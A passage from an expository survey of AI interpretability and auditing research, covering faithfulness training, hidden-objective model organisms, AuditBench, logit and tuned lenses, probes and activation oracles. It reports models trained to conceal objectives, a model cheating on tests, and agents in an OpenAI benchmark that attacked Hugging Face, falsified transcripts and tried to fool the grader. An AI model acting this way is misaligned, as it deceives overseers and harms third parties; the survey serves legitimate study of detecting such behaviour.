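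This is a fair objection to calling the whole chain of thought unfaithful. But it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know why the model chose C over D, because the whole answer is the professor's opinion. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes whether a model mentions a hint from the broader question of whether its reasoning is faithful, and cites a study that also found frequent unfaithfulness on ordinary prompts.

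Methods developed on hints may also work only on hints. Hase and Potts provide the best evidence on this, because they trained models to be more faithful and then measured how far the improvement generalized.

### Training models to acknowledge hints

Their method turns counterfactual simulatability into a training signal. For hints, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question with the hint and without it.
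2. Show a second language model, called the monitor, the version with the hint, along with the chain of thought and the answer. The monitor predicts what the model answers without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain of thought to describe the hint's influence accurately. Allow up to ten attempts for the monitor to get the prediction right.
4. Train the model towards the chains of thought that led to correct predictions and away from those that misled the monitor.

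The monitor is also wrong if a chain of thought claims that a hint mattered when it didn't, so the model can't succeed by always confessing. The score reflects this. It is the geometric mean of two shares, the influenced answers that the monitor catches and the uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

G-mean = √(share caught × share cleared)

If hints change 35% of answers, a monitor that never reports an influence will be right 65% of the time. Its G-mean will be 0, because it catches none of the changed answers.

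Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. On a set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, while it wrongly reported an influence less than 3% of the time. The improvement extended to hints that the researchers had kept out of training. Instructing models to reason faithfully or increasing their reasoning effort helped much less.

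After training, the model wrote in its reasoning why eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still answered "no". The training rewards a model for disclosing that it defers to users but does not discourage it from deferring.

When Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions, such as the same question about a different substance or with "most" changed to "least", the monitor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In two of the four sets of questions, even this gain came from the model answering more consistently, which made its answers easier to predict without its reasoning. The gain is in accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier G-mean figure. But training on hints did not improve performance on ordinary questions, and training on ordinary questions did not improve performance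 on hints, which is more direct evidence that the skill is narrow.

The improvement was narrow even among hints. For hints that supported an answer, training raised the G-mean of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, from 34% to 72%. For hints against an answer, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Before training, the 235-billion-parameter model did no better on unfamiliar hints than one with 4 billion parameters (both scored 35%), but after training it reached 70% and the smaller model 61%. These models seem to have learned to report certain kinds of outside influence, which is useful for catching flattery or leaked answers, but not to explain themselves in general.

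### Behaviours planted by training

A hint affects one answer, but researchers can also train a lasting tendency into a model. They then test whether auditors, who may be people or programs, can discover the tendency without being told the details. Researchers call a model trained this way a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

Marks and colleagues turned this into an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores responses during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This showed that people could uncover a hidden objective, but four teams and one model were too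 few to show which tools were responsible. The game was also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again.

Cywiński and colleagues made the game easier to repeat by replacing the human auditors with small language models and giving the target a simpler secret. An earlier paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had introduced a model that gives hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the board game Taboo. The word does not appear in the training text, but the model must use it internally to produce sensible hints. Cywiński and colleagues trained Taboo models on three words and added two other kinds of secret. One model followed instructions written in a simple code and refused to reveal them. Another gave advice suited to a woman or a man while denying that it knew the user's gender.

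The auditor saw one exchange with the model and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. Some tools, such as sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, read the model's activations. The logit lens lists the words that an intermediate layer is closest to predicting. Other tools only changed the text the model had to continue. In one, called prefilling, the researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. They also had the model write the user's next message, because they thought it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant.

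Prefilling and writing the user's message were the most successful tools. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, these tools helped the auditor find the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The tools that read activations also helped with those two secrets, but less. None of the tools did well on the Taboo word with direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations. When the model gave hints about the word instead, reading its activations usually helped. Reading the activations of the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret, mostly did not help, which confirms that the useful information came from the planted secret.

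### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to behaviours that would matter in a deployed system. They planted 14 in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on fictional documents that described it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either with examples of replies that didn't reveal the behaviour or with such examples plus a penalty for confessing. The combinations produced 56 models.

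The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
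| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Generated prompts" are varied inputs that another language model wrote for the tool. Without them, the agent did not use the tools well, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Allowing ten guesses makes these success rates higher than a developer would achieve if they had to act on a single conclusion.

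Tools that read or changed activations helped most on models that had learned from documents and had only seen examples of non-revealing replies, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations and given the same kind of examples. On models penalised for confessing, they lowered success by about 4 points. For the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with penalties, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

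Despite these averages, some tools clearly helped with particular models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder listed features about AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the activation tools helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

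Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without improving the agent's conclusions, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder listed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering for honesty instead made the target confess to faults it did not have, which the agent then pursued. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, so a low score does not show that a tool's output was uninformative. However, Karvonen and colleagues used much stronger observers and also found no benefit from activation tools on ordinary behaviour.

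### How the planting affects the result

Even the successes may overstate what activation tools can do. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means briefly training a finished model on text about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations before and after such training. When they amplified the average difference and added it back to the model, the text it wrote often revealed the planted behaviour. A tool that works on these models may be detecting the recent training rather than the behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues found the activation tools unrealistically effective on their first Taboo models, so they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related text.

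Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven methods to plant each quirk and adjusted the training so that every version showed its quirk about equally often. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match their models this way, so some of the differences they found between training methods may reflect how strongly each model showed its quirk.

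Models with matched behaviour were not equally easy to read. When activation oracles read activations from unrelated prompts, they did much better on some versions than on others. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model, but the most realistic method usually produced models that were among the hardest to read. That method mixed the quirk into the data that developers had originally used to train the model on human preferences.

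The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in fresh models distilled from them, which learned the quirk by imitating their responses. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training text leaves an unnatural style that the distilled models don't pick up. If so, part of the tools' success on standard model organisms comes from this style, which would be missing from a model whose behaviour emerged gradually.

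Mixing in unrelated text, the obvious remedy, was unreliable. Minder and colleagues had found that it made quirks harder to read, but in eight comparisons with activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data and recommends training on preferences rather than demonstrations. Its measures of realism correlate with auditors' performance, but it does not show that greater realism causes the difference.

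The quirks in *The Model Organism Lottery* were trivial and the models tiny, so the size of these effects in a large model is unknown. Still, the effects it found were large enough to make a tool's score on one model organism a poor predictor of its score on another with the same behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several versions, including distilled ones, and reporting how strongly each version shows its behaviour.

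### Inferring motives when nothing was planted

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Nobody had planted a reason for this. Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, tried to work out why the agents had done it from what the agents had written. They published their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

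They had two main sources. One was a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought.

To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into a target program. The natural assumption is that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked, for these reasons:

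- Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had little need to steal flags.
- In their messages and reasoning, they expressed a belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag by an unintended route.
- Many of them had tasks that were impossible by the intended route, so they needed a way to fool this check.
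- Most of the activity on the board before the attack went into projects for doing so, such as altering transcripts or interfering with the grading. The attack grew out of one of these projects.

The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had. This makes their written reasoning more credible as an account of their motives, because their long effort to disguise how they had obtained the flags would have been pointless under the real rules but makes sense given the belief they expressed. The same belief also appeared in the messages and the private reasoning, and hundreds of agents acted on it.

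This evidence is still weaker than what a hint test provides. In a hint test, a researcher can remove the suspected hint and run the model again, whereas this conclusion is based mainly on records. Hint tests also show that a model's reasoning can omit an influence, so the investigators could be more confident that the agents had the motives they stated than that they had no others.

The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. The datasets also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of the two-month episode.

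There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. A language model that summarises a chain of thought has the same weakness as the text-only judges of explanations.

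In a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, one investigator claimed a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of some important topics, including how the agents thought about helping one another and whether they knew their actions were unwanted. That claim is reasonable for patterns that recur across many transcripts, but much harder to defend for any single agent. The records also can't show why training produced agents that would act on such motives. According to The Decoder, METR wants root-cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

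## Reading predictions from a network's intermediate layers

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work from what the agents had written. A researcher with access to a model's activations can also look for predictions that the model has not stated.

### The logit lens

A layer of a language model does not usually replace a token's activation. It adds to it:

new h = h + F(h)

Here h is the activation going into the layer and F(h) is the list of numbers the layer adds. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation, a step called LayerNorm, and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies these final steps to an earlier layer:

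LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] W

The result is the score each possible next token would get if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, the predictions from successive layers move fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails on several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the last token the model had read. On a sample text, it produced no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

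Reading a prediction directly from an intermediate layer can give misleading results for two reasons. The method replaces the later layers' contribution with zero, which is unnatural if those layers normally add some typical amount. Wang and colleagues met the same problem when they set attention heads to zero. Layers can also represent the same information in different ways, so an output step designed for the last layer may misread an earlier one.

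### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected both problems with a learned adjustment for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

A is a table of numbers that converts the layer's format into the last layer's. The list b stands in for what the later layers usually add. To find A and b, the researchers left the model's weights alone, ran it on ordinary text and minimised the average of

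D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p is the model's final distribution, q is the lens's distribution, and the sum runs over every token v. This quantity, the KL divergence, is 0 when the two distributions match. It grows when the lens gives a low probability to tokens that the model favours. The correct next word doesn't appear in the formula, so if the model is about to make a mistake, the lens should learn to predict the mistake.

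In an invented example, a 12-layer model reads "The glass rolled off the table and". The top guesses might be:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | and | the |
| 5 | and | fell |
| 8 | table | fell |
| 10 | fell | shattered |
| 12 (output) | shattered | shattered |

According to the tuned lens, this model has settled on its answer by layer 10. Belrose and colleagues measured the layer at which Pythia 12B, an open model, settled on its answers to 11 sets of questions. It tended to settle at a later layer on questions it had taken longer to learn during training.

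The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model tested. Perplexity measures how poorly a predictor does on real text, so lower is better. A lens that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The tuned lens was also less biased towards particular words. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

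Low perplexity does not prove that the lens uses the same information as the model, because A and b might use patterns that the later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues therefore searched for the directions in the activation (weighted combinations of its numbers) that most affected the lens. They fixed each direction at its average value, then measured how much the lens's output and the model's output changed. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction affected the lens strongly but the model only a little. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses.

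The readouts also helped detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. A program that looked for unusual sequences of layer-by-layer guesses detected them almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method, which measures how unusual a middle layer's activations are without translating them into words, did about as well or better on most tasks, so detecting injections may not require readable predictions.

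### Intermediate steps and the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that when a model needs an intermediate step to reach an answer, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step. This weakness is unsurprising, because the lens is trained only to match the model's final output.

Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, calculates the conversion table from the model's own behaviour:

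J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

JacobianLens(h) = LogitLens(J h)

Each entry of J measures how much a small change in one number of the activation changes one number in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The researchers average over a thousand prompts to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context. If J leaves h unchanged, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

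The researchers applied the lens mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. At intermediate layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left the rest unchanged, the answer became 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

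The direction for "spider" might contain some "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' directions and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". In a broader test on questions about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked. Most failures were cases where the original concept had shown up weakly in the lens.

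The same study shows that a readout can find information the model does not use for its current task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and set it different tasks. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all of them. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when its task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

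A readout can also miss information that the model uses. When asked to continue a text with lines of equal length, the model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of the character count, but no numbers appeared in the lens output. Numbers appeared only when the model had to report the count or calculate with it. The lens can also show only concepts that a single token can name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

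Gurnee and colleagues compare the words in the lens to the contents of a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain holds the information available for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The lens is of practical interest because it may reveal thoughts, in this functional sense, that a model does not write down. In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Removing the directions for these words sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments did not cover cases like this.

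### Linear probes and control tasks

Lenses translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. To look for other information, such as whether a word is a noun, researchers train a linear probe. They collect activations, label each one with the correct answer, and fit a list of weights w for each possible answer. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each number in the activation h by its weight and adds up the results, written w · h. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score.

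A probe that predicts well on new examples shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the answer, but the probe may be doing much of the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be number 17. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

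| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it could also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

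Control tasks can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Each random label depends on the word, so activations that clearly identify words also make the control task easier.

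A good control rules out the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation patch from a chain of thought would succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main results beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

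*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's activations encode a property. High selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the property, which only an intervention could establish. In the clinic, a probe could probably recover a patient's postcode from the triage model's activations because the model had read it, even if the postcode had no effect on the ranking.

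### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet one token at a time, it sometimes chooses the rhyme before starting the second line instead of improvising until the last word. They approximated the model with a second network whose 30 million features are easier to label, traced which features led to the final word, and tested the result on the original model.

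After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which suggests that the model was building a line that could end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording before the rhyme changed to suit "habit".

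They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model replaced "Illuminating the peaceful night" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

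Adding a word shows that the model can write towards a target, but not that it normally sets one. The evidence that it does comes from the features it activated on its own and from the effect of suppressing them. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rest, or it may have planned them in a way the features didn't capture. The researchers also acknowledge that their published examples are successes, and that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

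The Jacobian lens gave a similar result on a newer model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, as expected if the model was writing towards the new ending.

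### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess engines usually look ahead by running a program written to search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn to look ahead without such a program. They used the network from the engine Leela Chess Zero without its search program and had it choose a move in a single pass. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate activation for each of the 64 squares.

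Looking ahead would matter most in difficult positions, so the researchers started from 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, Leela moves, the opponent replies, and Leela moves again. A probe took the activations from the starting position and the landing square of the first move as input, and predicted the landing square of Leela's second move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

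To test whether Leela used this information, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered the starting position so that the best move changed, then patched activations from the altered position into the original run. They measured the effect in log odds, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the landing square of Leela's second move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

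The researchers also found an attention head that seems to carry information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. These interventions provide strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. However, the puzzles were unusual because in 83% of them the opponent replied on the square where Leela had just moved, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives.

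Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that a chess network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the network drops the right move, and attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. If so, a researcher could correctly read a winning line from the network's middle layers and still be wrong about which move it will play.

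### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error on an 8-by-8 board. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a component for simulating the consequences of its moves.

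Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent stores for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board directly, so the agent had evidently done some of the computation needed to predict its own moves. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate during the wait.

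They then tried to change the plans in levels they designed with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To mark a square with an answer, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the square's activation. They marked the squares on the short route "never" and pointed the agent, or a box, towards the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after additions of similar size from untrained probes.

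| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Untrained probes also worked sometimes, and their results varied widely, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the agent's preferred route. But trained probes worked much more often. The researchers also marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest, and in the examples they show, the arrows decoded afterwards follow the new path. This supports calling the arrows a plan and not just a forecast of moves. It is harder to know what to probe for in a language model, because there is no board on which to map a plan.

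### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Sokoban probes learned from what the agent went on to do, and the chess probe learned from known best moves, so none of these readouts of plans depended on human opinion for its labels. For many questions, though, people's judgements are the only labels available. A readout trained on them may report what a human would believe instead of what the model predicts. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

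Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model predicts that a patient has a heart condition, so it trains a probe on past cases that doctors have labelled "ill" or "healthy". The probe might learn to report the model's prediction, or it might learn to report what a doctor would conclude from the same record. As long as the doctors and the model agree, these are the same, so the probe's accuracy cannot show which one it has learned. Now suppose an ill patient's record contains another patient's normal heart trace by mistake. The model might detect the mismatch and predict illness, while a probe that had learned to report doctors' conclusions would still report "healthy".

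Control tasks don't solve this problem, because the model may represent both the correct answer and the one people would give. Representing what people would say helps a language model predict the human writing it is trained on. More labels of the same kind don't help either. The hospital would need correct labels for cases that doctors get wrong, which are the hardest to obtain. An intervention can rule out a readout of information the model doesn't use, but a model that writes for people may well use its estimate of what they believe.

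The tuned lens is trained on the model's own output instead of human labels. Belrose and colleagues note that this training does not reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. But the lens shows which word the model is likely to output, and that may be the word a doctor would write.

An intermediate layer can hold a better answer than the output. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which prompts contained worked examples with wrong answers. In three models, the accuracy of the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. They could identify the better layer because they knew the correct answers. Without a way to check the predictions, a reader would not know which layer to trust.

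## Describing activations in words and checking the words

The logit lens and its successors output single tokens, and a linear probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. Written descriptions have neither limit and can express anything a sentence can, including falsehoods, so anyone who uses them needs a way to test them against the activations.

### Labels for neurons and features

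Early methods described one unit of a network at a time. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that labels units in image networks. It collects the parts of pictures on which a unit is active and searches for the description d that maximises

log [p(d | picture regions) / p(d)]

Dividing by p(d), the overall probability of the description, keeps vague phrases such as "an object" from being chosen just because they fit most pictures. The descriptions agreed well with human-written ones. In a classifier where printed text happened to correlate with certain labels, the researchers used the descriptions to find units that responded to text. Deleting those units made the classifier more robust.

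For language models, Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, credit Bills and colleagues (2023) with first automating the labelling of single neurons, in GPT-2. The method has three steps:

1. Show a language model the passages on which the neuron is most active and ask for a label.
2. Give a second model the label and some text, without the real activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
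3. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the label's score.

Suppose the label is "contract law" and the text is "The tenant signed the lease on Monday". In this invented example, the numbers might be:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| tenant | 6 | 7 |
| signed | 3 | 5 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| lease | 9 | 8 |
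| on | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, so the label scores very well on this sentence. But if every formal document in the test set were a contract, the label "formal documents" might score equally well. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish a label that captures what a neuron responds to from one that captures something correlated with it. A label of the second kind may fail on other texts.

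Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers also use two simpler tests. In detection, a judge model uses the label to predict which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the judge uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on those words.

A label can score well by accurately describing when a feature is active, yet give no information about what the network learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that features from randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, can also score well. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to label. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem in heatmaps with their scrambling test, and labels should likewise be compared with those from an untrained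 network.

### Activation oracles

An auditor usually wants to know what a model represents at a particular point in a conversation, which a list of labelled features shows only indirectly. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one for each of three open models and one for Claude Haiku 3.5.

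A prompt for the oracle contains a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark in the row stands for one activation from the target model. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote the length of the arrow that a list of numbers represents in space. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers end up a similar size.

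The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about instructions. The target's assistant has followed an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers a question about its tone or its constraints.
- Yes/no classification. The researchers turned seven existing datasets into questions, such as whether a statement is true.
- Missing text. The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply these examples, with no human labels.

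Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built, which were fine-tuned models not used in the oracles' training. They asked a single question about each set of activations. When the target was asked directly for its secret word and did not reveal it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles also did at least as well as the best text-based tool on two of the three kinds of secret.

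In a fourth test, they gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The oracle could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even though the activations came from an unrelated prompt. Varied training data helped the oracle, and the version trained on all three kinds of example did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

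The question put to an oracle can distort its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. In one case, the target had responded to a request about bypassing electronic locks, but when asked about the target's answer, the oracle invented a story about a memorable brand name. Their oracles had a narrower training set than Karvonen and colleagues', which probably made this worse. But any question gives an oracle something to build a plausible answer around. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle could guess "yes" without using the activation.

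### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, therefore developed a method that doesn't require asking a question. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input into a code and rebuild the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

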